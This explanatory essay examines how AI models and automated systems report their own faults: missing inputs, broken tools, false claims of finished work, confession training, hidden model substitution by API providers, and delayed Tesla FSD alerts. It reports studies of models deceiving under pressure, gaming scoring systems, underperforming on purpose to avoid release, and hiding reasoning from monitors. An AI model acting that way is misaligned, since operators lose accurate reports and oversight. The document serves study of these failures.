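OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, but kept the questions. A correct response would point out that there is no chart. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave a confident answer anyway in 86.7% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

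This is a large improvement, but 9% still matters if attachments often go missing. If a fault at the hospital drops the scans from 1,000 requests, a model with that rate would describe about 90 scans it never received. The figure also measures only missed detections, so a model that always replied "I can't see an image" would score perfectly and be useless. A full evaluation needs to include requests that still have their images.

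A missing chart is also easy to notice. A letter with half a page cut off, or a scan attached to the wrong patient's file, is harder to notice because the context still looks complete. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asked for further details much less often than GPT-5.2 in realistic health conversations, and lists this as a weakness when information may be missing. A model can therefore get better at one way of reporting gaps while getting worse at another.

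Anthropic uses the term *input hallucination* for cases in which Claude misdescribes its own context, by claiming to have tools that nobody provided or inventing the content of missing inputs. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, uses this term and also reports that Mythos Preview rejected the false premise of a question in 80.0% of cases, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. If Mythos Preview's rate carried over, a clinician who asked why a patient stopped taking a drug the patient never took might still get an invented reason about one time in five.

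Experimenters can test whether a model reports a fault by disabling one of its tools. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra tasks that would normally require a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the models failed to disclose this in their final messages. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's. An operator would also want to know the absolute rate on their own tasks, because a tenfold drop could be from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%.

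A model's instructions may affect whether it reports a failure. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested agents with deliberately broken tools and the standard instructions of smolagents, a framework for building agents. The researchers found nothing in the instructions that encouraged deception. The one line they considered a possible influence begins "Don't give up!" and puts the agent in charge of solving the task. They regard this as normal practice, and it does make the test realistic, but the instruction also conflicts with reporting "the search tool is down, so I couldn't finish".

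### Claims of success on unfinished work

A coding agent typically ends a task with a message about what it changed and which tests it ran. A busy engineer may read nothing else, so this message works as a status report. It can be false even when the agent's context contains all the facts needed for an accurate report.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for false claims that it had completed an action, run a check, had access to a tool, or was still working in the background. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims four times as often as Astra at the highest reasoning setting. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the instructions its products use to prevent it, so the rates in normal use should be lower.

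In an older estimate, OpenAI found deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's across a large set of conversations representative of ordinary ChatGPT use. OpenAI suggests that reasoning models may learn to lie about finishing a task because claiming success earns a high reward in training. This is similar to Kalai and colleagues' argument about guessing.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 acted as though existing work was its own more often than GPT-5.4 did, which is a less obvious kind of false claim. OpenAI tested this by cutting off its own staff's coding sessions partway and letting GPT-5.5 continue, with software simulating the replies of outside tools. The simulation was realistic enough that a model asked to pick the real session from a pair was right only 52.5% of the time. Nearly all the problems in this test were minor, but an engineer who relies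 on an agent's account of what it changed could review the wrong code.

Pressure can greatly raise these rates. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine models as agents that use tools and edit code, first under neutral conditions and then with inducements to deceive. Across three families of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's deception rate rose from 1.5–2.2% under neutral conditions to 31.7–47.8% with inducements. For the related GPT-5.6 Terra, the rate in one family of tasks rose from 5.5% to 84.7%. Another language model, Claude Fable 5, was the main judge of what counted as deception, so its mistakes could affect the figures, though hardly enough to explain increases this large.

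Suppose an agent finishes 80 of 100 tasks and falsely claims success on 5 of the other 20. It reports success 85 times, and one report in 17 is false. If a tight deadline in its instructions raises the number of false claims to 15, the engineer sees 95 reports of success, but each is less reliable because about one in six is false.

Results also vary widely between companies. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, measured how often models exploit gaps in a scoring system to get a high score without doing the task. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of only 0.8% and Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, one of 4.1%, but Grok 4.7, from SpaceXAI, reached 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google DeepMind, reached 62.8%. Such a model delivers work that looks finished, and these figures don't measure whether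 it would admit the shortcut if asked.

### Planting a concept in a model's activations

All the faults described so far appear in the model's context or in its work. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that tested whether a model can also report on its own activations.

The method, *concept injection*, needs a list of numbers that stands for a concept. To get one for text in capital letters, an experimenter can run the model on a sentence in capitals and on the same sentence in ordinary letters, and subtract the second set of activations from the first. This difference is a vector v. While the model answers an unrelated question, the experimenter replaces its activations h with

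h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength of the injection. The researchers told the model that they might inject a "thought" in this way and asked whether it noticed one. In control trials they injected nothing.

The main difficulty with self-reports is that a model may only be imitating what people write about their thoughts. In this design, the text in the context can be the same whether or not there is an injection, so a model that only imitates should report injections equally often in both kinds of trial. If it reports them more often when there is one, the information must have come from its activations.

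Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes correctly identified the trials in which a concept had been injected and named the concept. Some other models did too, at lower rates. A success is stronger evidence if the model reports the injection before writing anything about the concept, because it can't have inferred the injection from its own strange output. The published example with capital letters meets this condition.

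The false-positive rate is as important as the detection rate. Suppose a model reports 20 of 100 injections and raises no false alarms in 100 control trials. All 20 of its reports are right, but 80 of its 180 denials are wrong, so its denials are only slightly more reliable than guessing. If it also raises 20 false alarms, its reports carry no information.

A success can have other explanations. An injection might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, and a control trial without an injection can't rule this out. Experimenters can test for it by injecting a concept and asking questions whose correct answer is "no". The injected vector also makes related words more likely, so the model might name the right concept without detecting anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up, separates these possibilities by scoring detection alone, detection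 together with the right concept, and identification when the model has to name a concept. It also tells the model that half of the trials contain an injection, which makes "yes" a reasonable guess.

Some of what a model writes about an injection is probably made up. Opus 4.1 described the injected concept as "overly intense" and as standing out unnaturally. The Anthropic researchers think these details may be embellishments prompted by the wording of the question, with no basis in the model's internal state. An operator reading such a report has no way to tell which details are based on the model's activations.

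*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reaches a negative conclusion about a more everyday kind of self-knowledge, what a model knows about language. The dispute over whether models can introspect depends partly on what counts as introspection. A model's description of itself may be accurate only because it fits language models in general, or because any capable observer could have predicted the same thing. A strict test therefore compares the model's predictions about itself with a second model's predictions about it. The result suggests access to something internal only if the model predicts itself better than the second model does.

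Even if models could reliably detect injected concepts, they would not necessarily be able to monitor their own hardware. Experimenters strongly inject a concept that has a name, whereas a flipped bit or a rounded weight matches no named concept and may spread small errors over thousands of activations. A damaged model also has no undamaged copy of itself to compare with, which is the problem Preparata and colleagues found with a unit that can only test itself.

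### A separate reward for admitting faults

If models hide problems because training rewards success, developers could reward honesty separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to do this. After answering, the model receives a request for a *confession*, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, analyses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

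During training, a second model scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated on a task can keep any reward it got by cheating and receive more for admitting it.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect training to favour honest confessions. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that an honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance, so training favours the trick. In the confession, denying the trick might also fool the judge half the time. But an admission is easy to write and verify, since the model can point to the trick in its own code. If the judge accepts admissions more than half the time, training favours admitting the trick.

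OpenAI tested this by deliberately training a model with a weak judge. One task was to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after a sentence regardless of its real length. As training went on, the judge caught fewer and fewer of these failures. The confessions became more accurate even though the same judge scored them, and they eventually reported nearly all of the model's failures.

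OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and ran it on tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and did not confess in 4.4% of cases. Like a monitor's residual hazard, this is a share of all cases, not of violations. It would mean that about 9% of violations went unconfessed if the model broke instructions in half the cases, but 44% if it broke them in a tenth. An operator should therefore ask for the share of violations that go unconfessed.

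In a follow-up, Barak and colleagues used a somewhat improved version of the training and compared confessions before and after it. When the model had behaved well, training made little difference, because its confessions rarely reported bad behaviour even before this training. When the model had behaved badly, training made its confessions much more likely to state that it had broken a particular instruction. Before training, they more often expressed uncertainty about whether the bad behaviour had happened.

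Results on one test seemed to get worse after training. In that test, the model was told that a score above 50% would prevent its release, which gave it a reason to fail on purpose. The trained model often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't explicitly say that it did so to stay below the limit. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline. Still, an operator who reads "some answers are incorrect" would probably assume that the model lacked skill and miss that it failed deliberately.

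### Faults that a model can't confess

Most of the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its own mistake. This limit follows from the method, because OpenAI's judge usually has no independent record of the right answer and rewards a well-supported account of what the model believes it did. If the hospital's model has learned a wrong dose, it can list "state the correct dose" as an instruction, mark it as fulfilled, and cite the sentence containing the wrong dose as evidence. The confession would be sincere but would not reveal the error that puts the patient at risk.

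Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may answer honestly about the instructions on its list but omit a problem that nobody thought to ask about. They expect its *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, to be better at revealing such problems. In their first comparison, a monitor that read confessions often did worse than one that read the chain of thought, though confessions helped in some tests. Many of the tests checked whether a hint had influenced the answer, which a confession of wrongdoing wouldn't naturally cover.

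However, the chain of thought may become less useful. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected. Confessions still worked when the earlier model wrote no chain of thought, which is one of the stronger arguments for developing them.

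Barak and colleagues think it may also help that the same model writes both the answer and the confession, because it can draw on the activations behind its answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. They don't yet know how much this helps, and suggest comparing a model's confessions about its own work with its confessions about another model's. But if a false belief caused the error, that belief is still present when the model writes the confession, so both can fail for the same reason, as can the shuttle's detector and a monitor behind the same lens.

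OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and trained the model with relatively little computation and data. All of these results come from one company, which built the model, the judge and the method.

### Choosing what to ask the model

The hospital can learn a good deal without asking the model. Its software can count the attachments in a request, record whether the database returned an error, and, if the hospital runs the model itself, read the numerical precision from the server's configuration. A separate program can easily check an agent's claim that the tests passed by running them again. For these facts, the model's report is a useful second source, and a disagreement between it and the other checks is a reason to investigate.

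Among reports that only the model can give, admissions of problems warrant more trust than reassurances. When a model reports a missing image, a broken tool or a shortcut it took, staff can usually verify the report within a minute. The tests with removed images and the experiments with confessions support this, although the developers ran them on their own models. The absence of a reported problem is weaker evidence, because the model may hide a fault or fail to recognise it.

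Like any other confidence score, a percentage stated by the model deserves trust only after someone has compared it with results on the same task. Concept injection experiments have shown that some information about a model's activations can reach its answers, but they give the hospital no reason to accept "I feel normal" as a sign that the model is working properly. A statement about the server deserves no weight unless the hospital knows how the model got the information.

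The hospital can also test the reports it does use by creating faults. It could copy 100 old requests, remove the scan from each and count how often the model reports that it is missing. If the model reports all 100, the hospital can be 95% confident that the model would miss fewer than about 3% of missing scans in requests of the same kind. The hospital should also include intact requests to count false alarms, and repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change.

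## Showing which model and settings a hosted AI service is running

A hospital that runs its own model can read the numerical precision from a configuration file. Most organisations instead rent a model that a provider runs on its own servers. When a hospital does this, its software sends text to the model through an application programming interface (API). The provider can change the model or its settings without changing anything at the hospital, and the answers still arrive in the same form.

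For each part of a hosted AI service's operating mode, the table compares the information typically available to a clinician using a chat product, a hospital engineer using the API, and the model itself.

| Part of the mode | Clinician | Engineer | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | A name on the screen, if the product shows one | The name in the request, and sometimes one in the reply | A name from its training or instructions |
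| Reasoning effort (how much the model reasons before answering) | A selector, in some products | The value in the request, if the API accepts one | Usually no direct information |
| Context handling (which earlier text the service keeps) | The conversation on the screen | The text sent, but not always what the provider removes | Only the text that remains |
| System prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text) | Usually nothing | The hospital's own prompt, but not always the provider's additions | The whole prompt |
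| Hardware and precision | Nothing | Whatever the provider publishes | Nothing |
| Routing, and fallback to another model | A notice, if the product shows one | A notice or a name in the reply, if the provider supplies one | Nothing, unless software adds it to the context |

Most of these entries depend on what the provider chooses to show. But a provider can be wrong about its own service, as Anthropic was in two incidents.

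### Misrouted requests and corrupted output in 2025

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the model.

From 5 August, the service sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming version with a context window of one million tokens. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers.

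These percentages understate how many people the bug affected. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. If messages were routed independently, even a 0.8% misrouting rate would give someone who sends 45 messages a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message. But the routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. One user could get poor answers throughout a conversation while a colleague noticed nothing, which made the complaints hard to reconcile.

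The second bug began on 25 August with a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters. The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

Anthropic exposed the third bug while fixing another. In December 2024, it had found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature, which controls randomness, was zero. The cause was that some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit ones. The 16-bit format stores both 0.3012 and 0.3008 as about 0.3008, so two tokens can tie in one step while one of them leads in another. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it on 26 August 2025 when they fixed the mismatch. The workaround had hidden a fault in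 a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, and its behaviour could change when engineers switched on debugging tools. Anthropic switched to an exact method. It confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

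Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users had noticed, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Small average effects are also hard to measure. If a misrouted request is 10 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer, the average score falls by 0.08 points when 0.8% of requests are misrouted, and by 1.6 points when 16% are. On a test of 1,000 questions with a score of 80%, chance alone typically moves the result by about 1.3 points. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Nobody immediately connected the surge in complaints on 29 August with that day's load-balancing change.

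Anthropic's status notice *Model output quality* (9 September 2025) described two resolved bugs, one of which affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. The postmortem on 17 September added the percentages and the account of the corrupted characters. The notice also gave 4 September as the end of the routing bug, but according to the postmortem, the repair only began that day and was completed on Anthropic's own platform on 16 September. A user who got a poor answer on 10 September might therefore have ruled out misrouting too soon.

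This was a gray failure, in which the service kept responding but its users could tell that something was wrong. Showing users the model's name would probably not have helped, because the misrouted requests still went to a version of Sonnet 4.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Complaints about Claude's quality returned in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed them to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API.

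Anthropic made the first change on 4 March, lowering Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium, and explained it in a dialog in the product. At high effort, the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits. After complaints, Anthropic added notices at startup and a more visible selector, but most users still kept the medium setting. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

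The second change contained an undetected bug. From 26 March, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to reduce the processing needed to resume. Instead, it deleted the older reasoning at every later turn and kept only the latest block. The model went on editing code with less and less record of why it had made its earlier edits. Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. Anthropic believes the bug also made some users reach their usage limits sooner, because the service had to reprocess text it could otherwise have reused.

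This bug went unnoticed through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and finding the cause took over a week. The model could read only the text that remained, so it was poorly placed to report the loss. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

The third change was an instruction that Anthropic added to the system prompt on 16 April. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless a task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing beforehand had shown no decline. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. A single evaluation can't show how much of the users' dissatisfaction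 came from this instruction.

A status line showing "Opus 4.6, medium effort" would have revealed the first change. It would also have been accurate during the deletion bug, but it wouldn't have helped, because the fault was in how the software handled the conversation. Publishing the system prompt would have revealed the third change, though readers would still have had to guess that a word limit could make the code worse.

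In September 2025, Anthropic promised to develop more sensitive evaluations and run them continuously on its live systems. In 2026, its evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems users were reporting. Better evaluations of the model may not be enough to catch faults in the product around it.

### One name for several models

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as a single name for several models. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*, a router assigned each prompt to a regular, mini, nano or pro version, with an optional thinking mode for harder tasks. The router then failed for part of a day. On 8 August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that the "autoswitcher" had broken the day before, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

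The name "GPT-5" was still correct during the failure, but a user who got a poor answer couldn't tell whether the question was hard, the router had appropriately sent it to a small model, or the router had broken. Altman promised to make it clearer which model was answering each query and easier to turn on thinking manually.

According to The Decoder (2025), OpenAI also planned to switch users automatically to mini versions of its models when they reached their message limits, until the limits reset. Users can learn from such an announcement that a switch will happen, but they can't identify the answers that came from the smaller model unless the product marks each answer.

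API providers sometimes keep an old model name working after replacing the model behind it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) cites a public changelog showing that the provider Together AI redirected Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512 on 29 January. The redirect keeps programs from breaking, but customers who don't read the changelog may not learn that a different model now answers their requests.

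A more useful disclosure would come with every reply in machine-readable form. It would give the model that the customer requested, the model that answered, the effort setting and the reason for any difference. The hospital's software could then hold back answers from models the hospital hasn't tested. The name of the model that answered has to come from a measurement, as the valve's position should have at Three Mile Island. If the provider's software copies that name from the request, the two names will match even when the router has failed.

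### Asking the model its name

If a service doesn't report which model it is running, customers can't reliably find out by asking the model, because any name it gives comes from its training or its system prompt, not from the server.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, asked four models and their compressed versions about their identity, 500 times each. The answers contained only general information, such as the family name "Gemma" and the developer "Google DeepMind". Direct questions about a model's size or numerical precision succeeded less than 5% of the time. This is a serious weakness because a provider could save money by using a smaller or compressed model from the same family, which would give the same name.

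A provider can also easily make a model give a false name. When Cai and colleagues told Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models in the system prompt that they were LLaMA from Meta, the models identified themselves correctly much less often, although some occasionally contradicted the prompt. A dishonest provider could also detect the question "What model are you?" and send only that question to the model it advertises.

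### Comparing answers with a reference

A stronger test compares many answers from an *endpoint*, the address where a provider offers a particular model, with answers from a trusted copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this with a statistic called the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD). Let k(y, y′) be the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. The statistic is

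MMD = (average k within the reference) + (average k within the endpoint) − 2 × (average k between them)

Suppose the trusted copy answers "take one daily" and "take one nightly", and the endpoint answers "use one daily" and "use two daily". The two answers from each source match in two word positions. The four pairs from different sources match in 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1. The statistic is therefore 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. It would average zero if both sources followed the same distribution.

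To test whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor pools the answers, splits them at random many times and recalculates the statistic each time. The *p-value* is the share of splits that give a result at least as large as the original one. Four answers can form two pairs in only three ways. The original split gives 2 and the other two each give −1, so the p-value is 1/3. This is weak evidence, and a real audit needs many more answers.

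Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, with an average of ten answers per prompt from each source. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected a compressed or otherwise altered model about three times in four (a median *power* of 77.4%). In summer 2024, they tested 31 endpoints from nine providers with a false-alarm rate of 1% and found that 11 differed from the versions of Llama that Meta had published. One of Perplexity's endpoints differed from Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

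The test doesn't identify the cause of a difference, which could be compression, a decoding error or an undisclosed change of settings. The results are two years old. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and states that the team shared no results with any provider before publication.

### Honest differences and partial substitution

A provider can make detection harder by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests. In an experiment by Cai and colleagues, the power of the MMD test fell to about 5% when a fifth of the answers came from a compressed model. That is the same as its false-alarm rate, so the test did no better than chance at detecting the substitution.

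Honest providers may run the same model with different temperatures, penalties for repeated words or default system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, sets the threshold for flagging a provider high enough to tolerate these differences. At that threshold, an adapted version of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test, using 200 requests with short answers, never detected a provider that substituted another model for 10% of requests.

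The company's own method relies on the fact that honest settings tend to shift all the answers together, while a substitute adds a few that stand out. The auditor runs the claimed model locally and calculates the *surprisal* of each token, −log p, where p is the probability that the claimed model gives it. Each answer then gets the score

z = (total surprisal − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

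If the claimed model's own answers would have an average surprisal of 30 with a standard deviation of 5, an answer with a surprisal of 48 has a z-score of 3.6. The auditor first chooses the temperature that brings the sum of the z-scores closest to zero, which removes most of the shift they share. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

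Across 26 endpoints that appeared to be running as advertised, the method's highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, it detected at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test conditions. But it detected almost none when the substitute was the previous Qwen release from its developer's own platform, with default settings and longer answers. The method also needs the claimed model's weights, so customers can't use it on closed models such as Claude.

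Rare faults are even harder to detect. In the first weeks of Anthropic's routing bug, 0.8% of requests were misrouted. At that rate, an audit of 200 requests has a 20% chance of including no affected answers, assuming each request is misrouted independently.

### Monitoring an endpoint for changes

Customers of a closed model have no trusted copy, but they can compare the endpoint with its own past behaviour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" every hour and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities for the likeliest first tokens. These values vary a little even when the model stays the same, partly because a server processes several requests together. The test therefore averages 24 readings for each token and compares them with the next 24:

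S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where n is the number of tokens, and āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the averages for token i in the two periods. If two tokens average −0.5 and −1.2 in the first period, and −0.9 and −1.0 in the second, S is (0.4 + 0.2)/2 = 0.3. The researchers reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes in 189 endpoints over more than four months, 34 of them in models with published weights. They had no independent record of real changes to check these against. When they asked providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. The method works only where the API returns probabilities. On OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 23% of the reachable endpoints returned them.

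The 2026 follow-up by Chauvin and colleagues detects model changes using only the first token of each answer. It uses prompts for which two possible first tokens have almost the same score, because at low temperature a tiny change in the model can then visibly change how often each token appears. At temperature T, the ratio of their probabilities is exp(d/T), where d is the difference between their scores. If d is zero, each token appears half the time. If an update changes d to 0.01 and T is 0.001, the ratio becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, and one of the tokens almost never appears.

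Three samples of such a prompt all match by chance a quarter of the time, so the test combines up to five prompts, and the researchers counted only changes lasting at least four days. They monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight such changes, one of which matched Together AI's redirect of the Mistral model. Hourly checks would cost about 52 cents per endpoint per year.

Both methods detect that something has changed, but not what changed or whether the answers are worse. Neither would have revealed the Claude Code problems of 2026, because the API itself was working normally. Unusual test prompts are also easy to spot, and *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could send them to the genuine model.

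### Resellers and attested hardware

The most worrying results concern "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where the answers come from. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services used in 187 research papers, and tested 24 endpoints from three popular ones. Eleven endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which compares answers to selected questions with those of known models. On a set of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through Google's official API and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers caution that a fingerprint can support a claim that a reseller has substituted another model but can't prove it, and that a pass applies only to the period of the test.

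Hardware can provide stronger evidence through a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that can sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying the software and weights it has loaded. In a test by Cai and colleagues with 64 simultaneous requests, using this environment reduced the server's output by less than 3%, but the first token took 16% longer to arrive. Customers can rely on this evidence only if the provider offers attestation and they trust the chip's manufacturer.

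An attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that the program works correctly. In August 2025, a protected server could have proved that it was running Anthropic's approved software and the right weights while the approximate method was still producing the wrong tokens.

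## Warning a person in time to act

An accurate status report is useful only if it reaches someone in time to act on it. A car at 108 kilometres an hour covers 100 metres in just over three seconds. A US investigation into more than three million Tesla cars is now largely about how much warning their drivers get.

### Where the seconds go

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, broke this delay into parts in a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026. The letter, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. For each kind of fog, glare or dust that makes FSD hand over control, NHTSA asked Tesla for four intervals:

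- from the moment the condition comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged
- from recognition until the driver gets an alert
- from the alert until the system disengages

The decision and the alert both count from recognition, so adding up all four intervals would count some of the time twice. A driver who relies on the alert has to wait for recognition and then for the alert, and also needs time to respond. Adding these delays to the shuttle's stopping-distance formula, where v is speed and a is deceleration, gives

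d = v × (t_recognise + t_alert + t_driver) + v² / (2a)

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, though the averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20. The table uses 2.7 seconds as the response time. The other times and the braking rate of 6 metres per second squared are assumptions.

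| Stage | Time | Distance from 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Condition in view until recognition | 2.0 s | 60 m |
| Recognition until alert | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Alert until the driver brakes | 2.7 s | 81 m |
| Braking to a stop | 5.0 s | 75 m |
| Total | 10.2 s | 231 m |

If a stationary car is 200 metres ahead when the glare begins, the driver starts braking with 44 metres left and hits it at about 69 kilometres an hour. Saving one second at any stage before braking would cut the impact speed to about 12 kilometres an hour. The shuttle's monitor flags nothing until visibility has been poor for two seconds, and a car at this speed would travel 60 metres in that time.

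An average response time also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people take back control in a driving simulator in non-emergency conditions. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which a car moving at 30 metres a second travels 57 to 771 metres. Drivers would presumably hurry more in an emergency, but hurrying can make them drive worse. In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' notice of an obstacle. With less notice, the drivers decided sooner but generally handled the situation worse.

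The interval between the alert and disengagement also matters because the driver needs time to take over. If a system disengages one second after the alert and the driver needs 2.7 seconds, nobody controls the car for 1.7 seconds, during which it travels 51 metres.

In many of these experiments, the system allowed people to look away from the road. A driver who is watching the road can see the fog and brake without waiting for an alert, and Tesla's case depends largely on this.

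### The Tesla investigation

In mid-2021, Tesla began moving its cars from a combination of cameras and radar to cameras alone. It developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is software meant to detect when camera visibility is too poor and warn the driver. In the terms used for the shuttle, this system is a monitor that reports a degraded state.

NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024 after four crash reports. Its opening notice, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), covered about 2.4 million vehicles and described the problem as a failure to react appropriately to poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed stage, an *engineering analysis*. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) instead describes the alleged defect as a failure to detect a degraded state and warn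 the driver appropriately.

The 2026 notice covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Investigators found more such crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, which is another example of the dead zero problem.

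An alert immediately before a crash may be correct but too late to be useful. At 30 metres a second, an alert one second before impact leaves the driver 30 metres, but the average driver in the takeover studies would travel 81 metres before responding.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them.

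When NHTSA closed the preliminary stage in March 2026, it still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In April 2025, Tesla had also announced "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminated the loss of camera performance in glare. NHTSA has since asked for the tests behind this claim and a list of the crashed cars that had either change installed.

The failure rate of the monitor can't be calculated from nine crashes. Tesla said that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes some may have gone unreported as a result. To calculate a miss rate, investigators also need to know how often the system failed to warn but nothing was in the road, and how often it warned in time and the driver braked. NHTSA has asked Tesla how many correct alarms, false alarms and missed detections two versions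 of the detection software produced, and how often each correctly gave no alarm. It is also examining six more incidents that may be related.

In its July letter, NHTSA asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024, and whether anyone tested the effect on drivers. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster when the request came with a sound or vibration than when it was only visual. That comparison is mostly between different experiments, so it can't show what happened in Tesla's cars, but it is a reason to ask about the chime. NHTSA also asks about changes Tesla made to reduce unnecessary braking and slowing in poor visibility, and whether they led to more missed detections.

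NHTSA asked Tesla to classify the alerts from each crash as visual, visual with a sound, or not directed at the driver. Alerts of the last kind could help engineers reconstruct a crash, but they don't warn the driver.

### Whose job it was to notice

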